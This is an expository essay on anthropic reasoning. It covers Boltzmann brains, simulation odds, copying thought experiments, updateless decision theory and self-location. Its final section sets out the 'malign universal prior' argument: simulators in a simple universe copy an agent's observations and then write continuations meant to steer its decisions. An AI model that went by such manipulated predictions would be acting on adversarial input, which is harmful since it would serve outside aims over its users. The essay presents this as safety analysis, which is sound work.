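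The philosopher Arnold Zuboff had already argued, in his 1990 paper *One Self*, that identical experiences are one and the same. He imagines your brain at one end of a table and an exact duplicate at the other. A scientist stimulates both in the same way, so they have the same experience. The scientist then swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate. You wouldn't move to the far end of the table just because a quarter of your matter did, and the same seems true of the second, third and fourth quarters. Yet after four swaps each brain's matter is where the other's was, exactly as if the scientist had exchanged the two whole brains, and in that case you would expect to have moved.

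Zuboff finds it implausible that such a small difference in history decides where you are, and concludes that there was only one experience all along, occurring in both brains, just as *Huckleberry Finn* is one novel however many copies a shop has. But one could also conclude that there are two experiences at every stage and no fact about which of them continues yours. The swaps make it hard to say which brain is yours, but it is less clear that they show how many experiences there are.

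Zuboff's other argument is statistical. On the ordinary view, your existence required one particular sperm out of about 200 million to reach the egg first, and the same luck in every generation of your ancestors. If any conscious being would have been you, your existence required no luck. Zuboff compares this to finding a thousand coins on the floor, all showing heads. That result is 2^1000 times more likely if the coins are double-headed than if they are fair.

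The comparison is doubtful because no one could have named you beforehand, as anyone could have named the pattern "all heads". Somebody was likely to be born, and whoever it was could have given the same argument. Zuboff answers that the combination of matter and form that produced you was special for you whether or not it ever occurred. The argument also extends far beyond identical copies, and Zuboff accepts its implication that all conscious beings are the same person.

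*Are two identical instances of a quale the same thing as one?* reproduces a passage in which the physicist David Deutsch gives a different reply to people who count every copy equally. Deutsch imagines that space consists of identical layers, a million of them in London and one in Oxford. A man who travels between the cities wakes up in the dark and forgets which one he is in. A million times as many instances of him wake in London, but Deutsch doesn't think the man should bet on London at those odds, because he should count histories rather than instances. Quantum theory provides a measure for counting histories, but Deutsch knows of no good way to count repeated simulations and considers the question open. A computer that uses a million times as many electrons to store each bit does not seem a million times more likely to be the one you are in.

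A bet cannot settle this. If the man bets on London and is right, a million instances of him win in identical layers, but deciding whether a million identical winnings are better than one raises the original question again.

The simulation argument depends on the dispute less than it may seem to, because a civilisation that simulates its ancestors would produce many different people, and Deutsch's objection applies only to repeats of the same simulation. The dispute matters much more for exact copies, the most numerous of which may be Boltzmann brains.

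### Brains that form by chance

In the standard model of cosmology, the universe expands forever and keeps a temperature slightly above absolute zero. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, give this temperature as an energy of about 2 × 10^(−34) electronvolts. A brain is extremely unlikely to form by chance in such conditions, but the time available is unlimited unless empty space eventually decays into another state. Chance brains in exactly Anna's present state would then outnumber ordinary people in that state without limit.

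UDASSA may still favour an ordinary Anna because her address is shorter. Under equal counting, if the brains' experiences match hers, each brain gets the same share as she does, and she should be almost certain that she is one of them.

This belief also seems to undermine itself. Anna thinks the universe is so large because of the astronomy she remembers, but if she is a Boltzmann brain, her memories are random and give her no evidence about astronomy. If she is not one, she can trust the astronomy, but it again implies that she probably is a Boltzmann brain.

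Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that the instability is an illusion. In his example, you take a pill from a bottle you believe contains aspirin. You then read the label, which identifies the drug as Labelscramble and warns that it makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If you believe the label, you seem to lose your reason for believing it.

Elga answers by asking how likely you were to see this text on each hypothesis, and he reaches a stable conclusion in each of two versions of the story. In one version, you were certain beforehand that you would never see such a label unless you had taken the drug. You should then conclude that you took it, and your reason does not depend on being able to read labels correctly. In the other version, the drug makes people see 100 random characters, which would almost always be gibberish, whereas a printing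 error always puts the name of a real drug on the bottle. A readable warning is then strong evidence that you have not taken Labelscramble, though something else is probably wrong.

The second version resembles Anna's situation. Chance brains could have a far wider range of experiences than humans, and most of these would be chaotic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary human in a small universe has a 10^(−30) chance of having Anna's evidence, including astronomy that misleadingly suggests a large universe, while a typical chance brain in a large universe has a 10^(−1,000,000) chance. Unless Anna started with an extreme bias towards the large universe, she should conclude that the universe is small and that she is an ordinary human. If the astronomical evidence were so strong that even this explanation became wildly unlikely, she still need not conclude that she is a Boltzmann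 brain, because other explanations would compete, such as an elaborate conspiracy to fool her or her own insanity.

This answers the charge of instability, but if the indifference principle is true, Anna may have to reject the cosmology that her telescopes support. Elga does not decide whether the principle is true, and notes that without it Anna can be confident of being an ordinary human in a large universe. The calculation also uses a rule like SSA. A rule that favours worlds in proportion to the number of people with exactly her experience would raise her credence in the large universe again.

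Azhar and colleagues accept equal counting but respond differently. If Anna starts with even odds between a theory on which everyone in her state is an ordinary observer and a second on which only a fraction q are, her credences are as follows.

| | Ordinary observer | Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|
| First theory | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second theory | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 |

When q is tiny, only two possibilities matter: the first theory is true and she is an ordinary observer, or the second is true and she is a Boltzmann brain. She can do science only in the first case. Azhar and colleagues know of no sound way to rule out the second theory, but they reject it as useless because no one could use it and be right. This practical reason for ignoring the theory doesn't change her credence of nearly one half.

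### Simulation without a known ratio

Critics also argue that the simulation argument undermines itself. To believe that simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, Anna needs evidence about what computers can do. If she is simulated, her evidence describes the computers inside her simulation, and the world outside may be quite different.

Thomas avoids this by supposing that Anna is not simulated. Her evidence is then about the unsimulated world, and she can ask what ratio of simulated to unsimulated people to expect among those who live on something like twenty-first-century Earth. Thomas proves that if this description covers all her relevant evidence, her odds of being simulated are at least as high as the expected ratio. The expected ratio can be high even if the actual ratio is probably zero.

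Suppose that, if she is unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever runs such simulations and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. If being unsimulated has a weight of 9 in a world without simulations and 1 in a world with them, its total weight is 10. Equal counting gives being simulated in a world with simulations a weight of 100. The odds that she is simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or ten to one.

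Anna's odds depend heavily on whether she assumes she is unsimulated when she gives the world with simulations a 10% chance. If she assumes nothing about whether she is simulated, equal counting leaves a chance of only 0.1/101, or about 0.1%, that she is unsimulated and in that world. Her odds of being simulated are then about one to nine. Thomas's theorem still holds here, because the expected ratio, given that she is unsimulated, falls to 0.11. A critic can object that the argument treats ordinary forecasts of the future as if they already assumed that we are unsimulated, when our forecasts as a whole are in question.

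Thomas considers another difficulty, which is that Anna, if unsimulated, may know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Few simulators would compute so much empty space when they could make it merely appear to exist. If her description of people like herself includes living in such a universe, few simulated people fit it, and the expected ratio falls. If the description leaves it out, she has further evidence that she is not simulated. Thomas suggests that her evidence may only be that the universe *looks* vast, or that high odds of being simulated may prevent her from knowing more than that.

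Thomas argues that finding a laboratory running many simulations need not make us more confident that we live in one. Suppose the unsimulated world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of these runs another 100, and all the worlds have equal populations. There are 10,100 simulated worlds and one unsimulated world, so someone who knows only this should put the odds of being simulated at 10,100 to one. But the 10,000 worlds at the bottom contain no simulations. Someone who discovers simulations being run must therefore be in one of the other 101 worlds, and the odds fall to 100 to one. In general, the discovery raises the odds only if simulated people are more likely to make it than unsimulated people, and it isn't clear that they are.

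Another way to rebuild the argument starts from an objection to simple counting. Suppose Anna's kitchen table has a unique pattern of scratches, and in the ordinary story of the world she is unsimulated. Her descendants later simulate a million people, none of whom has a table like hers. If this story is true, only one person sees those scratches, so Anna can be certain that she is not one of the simulated people, however many there are.

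According to the rebuilt argument, she has no clear reason to start with that story. In other stories with the same structure, the unsimulated person has a different table and one of the simulated people has hers. These stories seem to have been about as likely as the first before she looked at the table. If each person has the same small chance ε of having her pattern, a story of this kind contains on average ε unsimulated people with it and 1,000,000ε simulated ones. Once she counts all the stories, the odds are again a million to one that she is simulated.

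This version replaces a claim about who exists in one world with a claim about prior probabilities across many worlds. It explains why small details like scratches don't prove that Anna is unsimulated, but it depends on which stories count as having the same structure, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Extravagant stories are also a problem, because one with 10^100 simulated people could dominate her beliefs even if she first thought it 10^50 times less likely than the ordinary story.

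### Observers inside a theory

Azhar and colleagues offer the most general recent version of equal counting. A cosmological theory gives what they call third-person probabilities, which describe the whole universe as an outsider would see it. An experimenter needs first-person probabilities, which describe what she herself will observe. To derive these, they imagine using the theory to generate a very long list of complete universes, each appearing in proportion to its probability. The experimenter should then reason as if her present moment had been drawn at random from all the moments on the list that share her subjective state, meaning everything she believes about herself and her surroundings.

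In their example, a theory allows two universes. The first has a probability of 1/3 and contains one person in Anna's state, who will have a heart attack within a day. The second has a probability of 2/3 and contains two such people, one of whom will have a heart attack. A list of 300 universes should contain about 100 of the first kind and 200 of the second. That makes 500 people in Anna's state, of whom 300 will have heart attacks, so her probability of having one is 60%. Dividing each universe's probability equally among the people in her state would instead give 2/3.

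The probability that she lives in a particular universe U is therefore

P(U) × n(U) / Σ P(V) × n(V),

where P is the theory's probability for a universe, n is the number of moments in it that share her state, and the sum runs over every universe V that the theory allows.

This looks like SIA, but Azhar and colleagues apply the weighting only within a theory. Otherwise, any theory could be made probable by adding a colossal number of observers to it. The restriction has an odd effect on the coin toss that creates two observers on heads and one on tails. An observer should give heads a probability of 2/3 if both outcomes belong to one theory, but 1/2 if the outcomes are two rival theories that start at even odds. Yet one can always combine two rival theories into a single theory in which chance decided between them. The answer then depends on how the possibilities are divided into theories,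 which doesn't seem to be a fact about the observer's situation.

Azhar and colleagues defend equal counting by showing that it maximises the expected fraction of observers who reach correct conclusions, if the theory is true. In an example from the physicist Alexander Vilenkin, everyone at a conference wears a hat that they can't see, and 80% of the hats are white. If they all bet that their own hat is white, 80% win, compared with about half if they guess at random.

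The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki had called this reasoning a "selection fallacy", because no process picked us at random from a group. They also argued that it would let us conclude that Jupiter has no large population of intelligent beings, merely because we would be untypical if it did. Azhar and colleagues reply that the principle doesn't apply to the Jupiter case, because humans and Jovians would not share a subjective state. They answer the charge of a selection fallacy with a thought experiment about clones, which also shows how equal counting differs from weighting by program length.

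### Five clones, counted and weighed

Suppose scientists put Anna to sleep, make five clones of her, and destroy the original. They place the clones in identical rooms numbered 1 to 5 in the order of creation, then randomly give each clone a second number from 1 to 5. No clone can see either number. The second number is random, so each clone should give every value a probability of 1/5. The room numbers were not assigned randomly, but bets on them do equally well. Suppose the scientists repeat the cloning 100 times, cloning every clone each time, and each clone wins $10 for a correct guess and loses $1 for a wrong one. By the end, 99.77% of the clones have made money, whichever kind of number they bet on.

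Weighting copies by program length gives the same shares here as counting them equally if the pointers use coordinates. The table shows the shares if the machine instead uses a short code for the order of creation.

| Room | Share by equal counting | Address | Share by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 10 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 110 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1110 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1111 | 1/16 |

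Each clone can now take a bet that pays her $3 if she is in room 1 and costs her $1 if she is not. The bet's expected value is a loss of 20 cents by equal counting (3/5 − 4/5), but a gain of $1 with this code (3/2 − 1/2). If all five accept, one wins $3 and four lose $1 each, so together they lose $1.

The betting argument can't prove equal counting because it assumes it. Adding up the money treats a dollar as equally important in every room, which anyone who thinks the clone in room 1 has half the measure will deny. If each clone's result counts in proportion to her measure, the bet gains $1.

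The two approaches are closer over many rounds. Suppose the scientists tell each clone her room number after every round, and her loss is −log2 of the probability she gave that number. With equal shares, her loss is log2 5, or about 2.32 bits, per round and 232 bits over 100 rounds. With the code in the table, the average loss over all clones is 280 bits. But the universal prior also gives weight to the hypothesis that every room has probability 1/5 in every round. If describing that hypothesis takes 30 bits, no clone who predicts with the universal prior has a loss of more than about 262 bits.

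The two approaches still disagree about clones whose histories follow a simple pattern. The universal prior favors simple patterns, so a clone who has woken in room 1 a hundred times in a row should be nearly certain that she will wake there again. Equal counting still gives her a 1/5 chance, because four of her five successors will wake up in other rooms after the next cloning.

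## Deciding for all one's copies at once, 2007 to 2024

When each copy of Anna bets for herself, the value of the bet depends on how one weighs the copies. In September 2007, Dai described a bet in which all the copies affect a single outcome, so the number of copies no longer matters.

A mad scientist has scanned Anna's brain, destroying it, and now runs her as a program. She can't escape, but he will support her husband and children if she wins a game. He throws a fair ten-sided die numbered 0 to 9, and she must guess whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 extra copies of her before she answers. The programs are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer.

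The die roll can be treated as ten equally likely universes, one for each face. The universe with the 0 contains 91 Annas, and the other nine contain one each. If every copy adds equally to her measure, UDASSA, the theory that weights moments of experience by the universal prior, gives a probability of 91/100 that the die landed on 0. But her family gets the money in nine of the ten universes if she answers "not 0" and in only one if she answers "0", so Dai would answer "not 0".

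One reply is that Anna's credence and her answer are both right, because they concern different things. Her credence of 0.91 is about what she will see if the scientist shows her the die. Her family, who have no copies, should give 0 a probability of 0.1, and the scientist pays them once per universe, not once per copy. Anna can also get the right answer from her own credence if she divides the credit for the payment among her copies. In the universe with the 0, 91 copies jointly bring about one payment, so each gets 1/91 of the credit. The answer "0" is therefore worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 to her, and "not 0" is worth 0.09. If the scientist instead gave every copy a pleasant evening for a correct answer, "0" would produce 91 pleasant evenings across the ten universes and "not 0" only nine.

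The case shows that Anna can do without the credence of 0.91, but not that it is wrong. Dividing by 91 only removes a factor that counting the copies put in. Dai attributes the appeal of such credences to the fact that nobody has been able to copy minds so far. The measure of a person's experience has therefore always been proportional to the measure of the outcomes she could affect, so it made no difference which of the two she used.

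A defender of UDASSA can also deny that the figure is 0.91. If pointers follow Anna through the copying, the copies share her original measure and the probability of 0 stays at 0.1. This reply works only for this version of the story, because if anything can increase Anna's measure, the scientist can do that when the die lands on 0.

### Against a single measure

The same day, Dai (2007) argued in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* that there may be no objective measure to use. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own prior, and Dai could not say what would count as a reason to prefer one.

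Computation is also only a small part of mathematics, as Dai learned from a textbook by Hartley Rogers. Dai had long known about oracle machines, imaginary computers that can answer questions no program can, but not how much else lies outside computation. Unless Anna is certain that no uncomputable structures exist, she needs a measure that gives them some weight when she makes decisions. Dai's measure based on set theory has similar gaps, and using it still requires choosing among formal set theories.

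These points show that nobody has found an objective measure, not that none exists. Finally, Dai argues that the die case makes such a measure unnecessary. If Anna bases her decisions on the outcomes she can affect, she never has to treat herself as a random sample, so she needs no measure to sample from. The weights of the outcomes can express how much she cares about them, and different people can care differently.

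Dai also worried that an AI with UDASSA built in would never accept that something non-computable exists, whatever the evidence. Bruno Marchal, another contributor to the mailing list, replied that even Peano arithmetic, a simple set of axioms for the whole numbers, is enough to prove that non-computable things exist. This reply seems to miss Dai's worry, because an AI could prove that theorem and still give zero probability to the device in front of it being non-computable.

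### Scoring a policy

According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai published the post *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009. It explained how to choose without first locating oneself, but did not yet use the name updateless decision theory (UDT).

Anna makes decisions by a procedure S, which takes a string X containing all her memories and perceptions and returns an action Y. The physics program runs S when it computes her brain, and the simulation program runs S when it computes the model of her. S always returns the same output for the same input, so it returns the same action for X in both programs. Anna should therefore consider how all the programs that depend on S would run for each action S might return, and choose the action whose results she likes best.

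McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version. The score of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all lists E.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible input. An execution history is a complete record of how a program runs, and E is a list of such histories, one for each program that Anna cares about. M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if S followed policy f, and U(E) is how good she considers the whole list. She finds the policy with the highest score and does what it prescribes for her input, without having to ask which program she is in.

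Often she will care about each program separately. U is then a weighted sum, w₁u₁(E₁) + w₂u₂(E₂) + …, where w is a program's weight and u is the value of what happens in it. In the die case there are ten programs, each with weight 1/10, and u is 1 if the family gets the money and 0 if not. "Not 0" scores 9/10 and "0" scores 1/10. One of the programs runs S 91 times, but that number does not appear in the sum.

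Dai's first version scored single actions instead of policies, so copies could fail to coordinate. Suppose two copies of Anna receive the numbers 1 and 2, and each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. When Anna scores single actions, neither copy has a reason to prefer either letter, and if both break the tie in the same way, they get nothing. When she scores whole policies, "A for number 1, B for number 2" is one of the best.

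The theory is called updateless because the weights never change, but Anna can still learn. What she does after seeing something affects only the programs in which S receives that input (and any that depend on her choice in some other way). The remaining programs add the same amount to the score of every option, so they don't affect which option is best. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Anna must state the probability of red before each draw, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that appears. The best policy is to state 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. These are the usual Bayesian answers, although she has not revised the weight of any program.

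UDT differs from ordinary updating when a choice in one situation affects what happens in another. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks Anna for $100. On tails it gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. If she starts with $100, a policy of paying leaves her with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves her with $100 either way. Under UDT she pays, even when she has already seen the coin land heads and knows that she will get nothing back. Many people would call that a waste of money. Paying looks more reasonable if the predictor works by running S, because the Anna who is asked may then be the one inside the predictor. Someone who updates could also pay for that reason, but UDT recommends paying whether or not the predictor runs S.

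The theory is incomplete. The 2009 post does not explain how M, which Dai calls mathematical intuition, could estimate how programs would run without running them. It also does not explain how to translate ordinary preferences about people and things into preferences about programs.

### Where simulations enter the decision

One reading of UDT is that Anna is all her copies at once until she learns something that separates them. This resembles the ensemble view, except that a program matters if and only if its course depends on what S returns. The physics and simulation programs meet this condition, but the printing program doesn't, because its stored string stays the same whatever she decides. It adds the same constant to every policy's score, so in practice Anna can ignore it without working out how likely she is to be in it.

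On this reading, "I am in a simulation" means that some of the places where S computes her decision are simulations. Evidence about computers and their owners is relevant to whether such places exist and how much weight they should have. The formula does not use the further claim that *this* Anna is the simulated one rather than her twin in the physics program.

The number of simulations can still matter. Suppose a universe contains the original Anna and 1,000 exact simulations of her, all of which will end tonight. Anna can spend $100 on a good dinner or on a flood barrier that will protect 500 people next year. All 1,001 Annas will choose alike, but only the original can protect anyone. If each dinner and each protected person counts as one unit of good, the dinner scores 1,001 and the barrier scores 500. If identical dinners count only once, the dinner scores 1 and the barrier still scores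 500. The proportion of Annas who are simulated is the same in both calculations, so the old dispute over whether identical experiences are one or many is now a dispute about what to value.

### Probability or concern

Only the product of w and u affects a policy's score. If Anna doubles a program's weight and halves the value of everything that happens in it, all her choices stay the same. Her behaviour therefore cannot show whether a large weight means she thinks a world is likely or cares a great deal about it.

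*What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists the second option as one interpretation: all possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much one cares about each. This removes some of the difficulty over universal machines, because preferences can be arbitrary. Two people who choose different machines would want different things, and neither would be mistaken about the facts. The philosopher Hilary Greaves had made a similar proposal for the many-worlds interpretation in 2003. In her proposal, a person about to make a measurement should care about all her future branches, and the probabilities express how much.

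The post *what does probability really mean* reports that many readers of the forum LessWrong seem to prefer this "measure of caring" to an objective amount of reality, though its writer has reservations, with reason. Suppose Anna cares only about worlds in which her lottery ticket wins. If the weights only measure how much she cares, she makes no mistake by spending her savings the night before the draw. A defender can reply that her preferences are unusual and most people happen to care more about simple, lawful worlds. But people seem to plan for tomorrow's sunrise because they expect it, not because they care more about worlds where it happens, and someone who would much prefer endless night expects it too.

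Anna could instead treat the weights she gives to different worlds as beliefs, and only the weights she gives to places within a world as how much she cares about what happens there. Adlam reached a similar position in 2024 without relying on UDT.

### Two kinds of uncertainty about where one is

A centred world is a possible world together with a place, time or person in it. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, calls uncertainty superficial if the centred worlds a person might be in belong to different possible worlds, and pure if they all belong to the same one. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has superficial uncertainty. In each possible world she wakes at exactly one time, her body determines when, and an outsider could assign the same probabilities to how long she slept. Dr. Evil's uncertainty is pure, because an outsider who knows everything about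 him and his duplicate has nothing left to be uncertain about. Nor did any process place him in one body instead of the other.

It is easy to turn pure uncertainty into superficial uncertainty by accident. Suppose someone makes two copies of Anna and dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Before they find a mirror, each is purely uncertain about her hair colour. If one of the dyes stings, and the copy with sore eyes doesn't know which dye it is, her uncertainty is superficial, because an outsider can also wonder what colour hair the copy with sore eyes has.

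*no you don't need self locating evidence* argues that no special category is necessary. If a person ends up in Paris in half of the trials and in California in the other half, the probability of each is 1/2, as with a die, whether or not there is a clone in the other city. That is correct if something determines where the person goes. Adlam argues that in a pure case nothing does, so there are no trials in which the same person sometimes ends up in one place and sometimes in the other.

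For Anna, this separates two views that the mathematics could not. If only one program exists and she doesn't know which, her candidates belong to different possible worlds and her uncertainty is superficial. If they all run in a single computation, her uncertainty is pure. Adlam argues that in pure cases any credences that obey the laws of probability are rationally permissible. Anna's 8/9 would then be open to ordinary criticism on the one-program view, but not on the ensemble view.

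### The practical argument

Adlam's first argument concerns betting. Suppose someone makes five copies of Anna, destroys the original, and keeps the copies in comas for a year. They receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, and each gets food in proportion to her number, so they wake with very different weights. Before they can notice this, each bets on her own number. They are subjectively identical, so they all bet the same way. If they want as many winners as possible, they should bet on 1, which wins for two of them. But they might care about each copy in proportion to her mass, an idea Adlam adapts from the philosopher David Albert. If mass is proportional to food, the copy numbered 10 has 10/18 of the total and the two numbered 1 have 2/18 between them, so all five should bet on 10.

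In general, let cᵢ be how much the copies care about the winnings of copy i. The best bets are those of someone whose credence in being copy i is

pᵢ = cᵢ / Σ cⱼ.

The goal fixes the credences completely, and no experiment could improve them, whereas a gambler who has decided to maximise her winnings on a die must still find out whether it is loaded. Adlam concludes that pure self-locating credences only record what a person cares about in practice. Negative values of c would lead the copies to accept bets on which they all lose, but any other choice is allowed. In *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam gives a case in which unequal concern looks sensible. If one of seven duplicates will die soon after the experiment, the duplicates may prefer bets that benefit the other six. Boltzmann brains mostly vanish before they could spend any winnings, so Anna may likewise choose to bet as if she were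 certainly not one.

### The argument from Bertrand's paradox

Adlam uses Bertrand's paradox to argue against the idea that equal credences might be right because they suit the evidence rather than because they win bets. The paradox is that treating the possibilities equally gives different answers depending on how one divides them up.

If someone drops a needle on a wooden floor whose boards are as wide as the needle is long, the chance that it crosses a crack depends on which outcomes are equally likely. If every angle is equally likely, the chance is 2/π, or about 64%. If instead every distance that the needle can span at right angles to the cracks is equally likely, the chance is 50%. Which assumption is correct depends on how the needle falls, and we can check by experiment. The first usually works because people drop needles without aiming, but it would fail for someone who was trying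 to hit the cracks.

The indifference principle divides the possibilities equally among conscious observers. One could instead give an equal share to each kilogram of observer, or use the squares of quantum amplitudes, as some many-worlds theorists do. In a pure case no process places anyone anywhere, so nothing could show that one division is better than the others. The philosopher David Builes defends equal shares because none of the usual reasons for favouring one possibility over another apply. Adlam answers that our reasons happen to balance in the case of a die, whereas no reason could ever bear on a pure case. This lack of reasons supports having no rule as much as it supports a rule of equality.

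The best reply to Adlam may be an argument from certainty, which she credits to Kelvin McQueen. Suppose Anna knows that 1,000 people have exactly her experiences and that none of them is simulated. She can then be certain that she is not simulated. If she instead knows that exactly one of the 1,000 is simulated, it seems she should still be nearly certain that she is not, yet on Adlam's view she may rationally be 99% confident that she is the simulated one.

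Adlam responds that Anna's certainty in the first case can be certainty that experiences like hers are incompatible with being simulated. A single simulation makes that claim false, however many unsimulated people there are, so we should expect a sudden change. This explains the change in that belief, but Anna can also ask whether she herself is simulated. In the first case she can answer no, because nobody is. It remains hard to accept that one simulation among 1,000 people removes every constraint on her answer.

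Adlam's treatment of Elga's coin toss also has a drawback. If Al is 90% confident that he is Al, his credence in heads is 50%, as before, given that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Adlam agrees with Elga that if Al learns that this condition holds, he should give heads its ordinary chance of 10%, because his uncertainty is then superficial and the coin toss settles it. She concludes that in such cases a conditional credence does not show what one should believe after learning the condition.

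A bookmaker could take advantage of this. Al would pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, with a refund if the condition is false. If he then learned that the condition was true, he would sell the ticket for 10 cents and lose 40 cents however the coin landed. He can avoid the loss by choosing a policy in advance, as in UDT, and caring nine times as much about Al as about the duplicate. With those weights, he should keep the ticket. But he would then be betting at even odds in a situation where the coin lands heads only one time in ten.

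If Adlam is right, the simulation argument has no force against someone who cares more about unsimulated people. It would show only that Anna should bet on being simulated if she cares equally about everyone with her exact experiences. This applies most directly to exact copies. Adlam says that if the simulated people have different experiences, the case is not pure, and Anna could ask whether her own experiences are compatible with being simulated, without counting anyone else.

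Adlam also holds that learning which place one occupies within a world should not change one's beliefs about which world exists. If so, one can't use pure self-locating credences to test the many-worlds interpretation against measurements, and Bostrom's method for testing theories of a universe in which every possible observation is made by someone may also fail. Adlam therefore distrusts scientific conclusions that depend on such credences. A defender of equal counting can instead reject her view, since we do seem to learn from measurements even if the universe is very large.

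### A universe that simulates itself

In the cases so far, a scientist, a predictor or simulators in another world made the copies. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a universe could also contain a computer that simulates that same universe, including the computer itself.

Wolpert models a universe that consists of a computer and its surroundings and changes in discrete, deterministic steps. The initial state of the surroundings is w, the program in the computer at the start is n, and the state of the whole universe after t steps is g(t, w, n). He mainly assumes that some program can compute g and that the computer can run any program on data it reads from its surroundings.

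Now choose a time t. We need a program n* that reads w and outputs

g(t, w, n*),

which is the state at time t of the universe in which n* itself is running. It may seem that n* would have to contain a complete copy of itself, with another copy inside that, and so on. A result from the theory of computation, Kleene's second recursion theorem, shows that it doesn't. For any computable task that takes the text of a program as one of its inputs, there is a program that performs the task on its own text. It can rebuild the text when needed, like the short programs that print their own code. So n* exists, and another program can find it.

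The simulation always finishes later than the moment it describes. If it finished describing time t by time t, the computer's memory would then have to contain a description of both the surroundings and the whole memory, and that description would be longer than the memory itself.

The theorem is less dramatic than it may sound. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer only counts steps until time t and then works out what its surroundings were doing. Its own state is easy to describe because it did almost nothing. In another, it computes successive states of the universe. Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that the computer's memory can grow without limit. Cosmology may not allow that.

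Suppose Anna nevertheless runs such a computer, and it computes her life in sequence. The simulation contains an Anna who runs a computer that simulates another Anna, and so on. Wolpert calls this an infinite regress, but each level lags behind the one above it, so only finitely many can have started at any given time. He argues that Anna could not find out by any experiment which level she is on, that every instance is equally her, and that it is meaningless to ask which is the real one.

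The last claim doesn't follow from the proof. Lewis's two gods can't tell which of them is which either, but they still live on different mountains. The instances of Anna also differ in what can happen to them. The theorem assumes that nobody interferes with the computer. If the outermost Anna switches it off at noon, she still lives through the afternoon, but the Annas inside stop before their own clocks reach noon.

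So if Anna's policy is to switch the computer off at noon, any Anna who reaches noon is the outermost one. If her policy is to leave it running, the others reach noon later and face the same choice, and none of them can tell which she is. The number of places that compute her decision therefore depends on what she decides. She can't base her decision on a prior count of them, but she can compare what would happen under each policy.

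## Simulators inside the universal prior, 2016 to 2024

In the 50-bit wrapper example, the simulation program was longer than the physics program because it contained that program. Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that some simulation programs could be shorter. The simulators' universe may have very simple laws, and its inhabitants may work out the rest, including what Anna sees. Most of the weight in M(x) could then belong to programs in which she is simulated by people with a reason to mislead her.

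### How the inhabitants of a short program could write our data

Xu (2020) sets out the argument in full in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A short program can compute a universe with simple laws, such as Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off depending on their neighbours. The program also needs an output rule, such as printing the state of one cell every million steps. If it runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in that universe, and they may learn its laws and notice that a very short program could compute it. They can then infer that their universe has considerable weight in the universal prior, and that events in certain places may become part of a program's output.

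Nobody can compute the universal prior, but suppose that Anna could and relied on it for an important decision. The beings simulate many universes, find hers, and copy the record of her observations into the places where a short program would probably read its output. The program now fits her data as well as the physics program does. After the record, they write whatever continuation would lead her to make the decision they want. M doesn't penalise long computations, so all this work doesn't reduce the program's weight.

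Xu compares this to an invented version of Python in which a programmer must type every letter of a command ten times. Ordinary Python has a command that runs any quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost any program in the new language is to type that command with each letter repeated ten times and put ordinary Python in the quotation marks. The shortest description of Anna's data might likewise involve simulating somebody else's universe.

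When a program copies her data and then departs from it, the departure does not make the program longer. It follows from the beings' own decision, as the rest of their history does, so it needs no extra instruction.

### The cost in bits

Suppose the physics program uses 1,000 bits for the laws and starting state and 500 for the pointer to Anna's senses. The simulators' program contains their universe and a rule for reading the output. We also have to add bits for whether the inhabitants decide to write anything and whose data they write, since both could have gone otherwise. If one civilisation in a million tries to write something, the first adds about 20 bits.

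The simulators need fewer than the full 1,500 bits to select Anna's stream from all the streams in all universes, because they care only about people who use the universal prior for important decisions. Most pointers read out the inside of a star or a cloud of dust instead. Suppose these people's streams have a share 2^(−s) of the total weight of all streams. If the simulators choose among them in proportion to weight, selecting Anna's stream takes 1,500 − s bits. The numbers in the table are invented.

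| | Physics program | Simulators, s = 300 | Simulators, s = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Place where the output is read | 500 | 30 | 30 |
| Decision to write | – | 20 | 20 |
| Choice of Anna's stream | – | 1,200 | 1,380 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,400 | 1,580 |

In the first case the simulators' program is 100 bits shorter than the physics program, which makes it 2^100 times likelier. In the second it is 80 bits longer. The complexity of our own physics cancels out, because the simulators also have to select our universe. Their program is shorter only if specifying their universe, their output rule and their decision takes fewer than s bits in total.

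Xu estimates some of these terms. One programming language can express the Game of Life in 6 bytes, which hold about 4 bytes of information. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for an output rule, and puts the total at perhaps 16 bytes, or 128 bits, within a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate, since nobody has shown that any pattern in an 8-by-8 square leads to intelligent life.

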